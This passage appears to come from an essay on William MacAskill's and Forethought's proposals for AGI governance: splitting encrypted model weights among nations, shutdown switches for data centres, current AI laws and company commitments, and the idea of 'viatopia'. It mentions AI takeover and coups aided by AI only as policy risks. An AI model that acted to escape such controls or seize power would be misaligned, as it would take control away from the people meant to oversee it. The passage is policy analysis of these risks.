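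Founding members would each hold part of the encrypted model. If any six of nine parts were enough to reconstruct it and five revealed nothing, five members could not steal the model, but any four could prevent its use by withholding their parts. This protects a stored model better than a running one, since someone has to assemble the parts to use it. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, so MacAskill would also give every founding member's leaders a switch to shut the data centres down. He accepts that the United States might refuse, and suggests that each member could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

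In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that a temporary, democratic coalition becomes more attractive if the first AGI project might turn into a world government. The case is weaker if AI progress is slower, because a single project might not become that powerful. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since first designing it, partly because he now thinks a very rapid software-driven takeoff is less likely. He also worries about bureaucracy and about concentrating more power than well-regulated companies would have.

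### What governments and companies have tried

By late 2026, most formal measures dealt with dangerous models and barely covered who holds power. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its requirements for human oversight of AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing do not apply yet. The Act also exempts military and national security systems, which a coup leader would most want to control. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

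Company commitments have a similar focus. In Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, but it decided for itself when to stop and resume.

International declarations have committed governments to even less. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to cooperate on understanding it. The later agreement between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping covered only information sharing.

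These measures could help prevent AI takeover and some recoverable catastrophes. They do almost nothing about gradual disempowerment, because none of them preserves citizens' bargaining power as AI replaces their work. They make AI companies more open, but otherwise do little to help a society correct its errors. They also restrain companies more than governments, so they offer little protection against a head of state who uses AI to stay in power.

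Decisions about space and digital minds have received even less attention. MacAskill points out that the Outer Space Treaty doesn't make clear which private uses of space it prohibits, and that the United States takes a very permissive view of private extraction. The Artemis Accords, a more recent set of principles for space exploration, are not binding. Anthropic has hired staff to work on AI welfare, but MacAskill thinks AI's economic and political rights need early discussion too.

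### Grand challenges and viatopia

MacAskill and his co-authors propose addressing "grand challenges", a broader aim than preventing existential catastrophe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines these as developments that force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Besides AI takeover and new weapons, they include concentrated power, digital minds, space, damage to collective knowledge, and the use of sudden abundance. *Against Maxipok* instead defines them by the threshold described earlier, a 0.1 per cent change in expected value.

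The list corrects the habit of treating alignment as the only problem, but it does not show which challenge to work on. Nobody can measure an effect of 0.1 per cent on the long-run future, so the threshold is of little use in close cases. Almost any major political dispute might pass it if someone assumed its effects would last. The four questions about breadth, side effects, timing and feasibility are more useful for choosing between measures, though answering them also depends heavily on judgement.

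Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes that society aim for "viatopia", an intermediate state on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill compares it to high ground that lost travellers should climb to before they know where to go. His provisional list of features includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. One version is the "long reflection", a safe period in which people work out what a good future would be before committing to one.

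MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, although past utopias often look terrible to later generations. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time. Since protopians also want peace and prosperity, viatopia is a useful aim only if pursuing it sometimes leads to different choices from theirs. For example, nobody urgently needs rules for distant galaxies today, so a protopian would probably ignore them until it was too late to stop the first country to arrive from keeping what it found.

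Other critics doubt that viatopia is achievable. Commenters on Forethought's newsletter worry that there will be too little time and public will to slow down and consider what should follow superintelligence. Charbel Raphael likes the idea but thinks no single approach is enough. He would combine it with local experiments and a budget for urgent problems, and notes that shared values usually emerge from history rather than design.

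In viatopia, MacAskill wants society to keep many futures open, but he also wants its institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. These aims conflict, because weak institutions could fall to a coup, while institutions that nobody can change would themselves be a lock-in and would preserve any mistakes their designers made. Expiry clauses and protected rights could each solve part of the problem, but someone would still have to decide which rules future generations may change.
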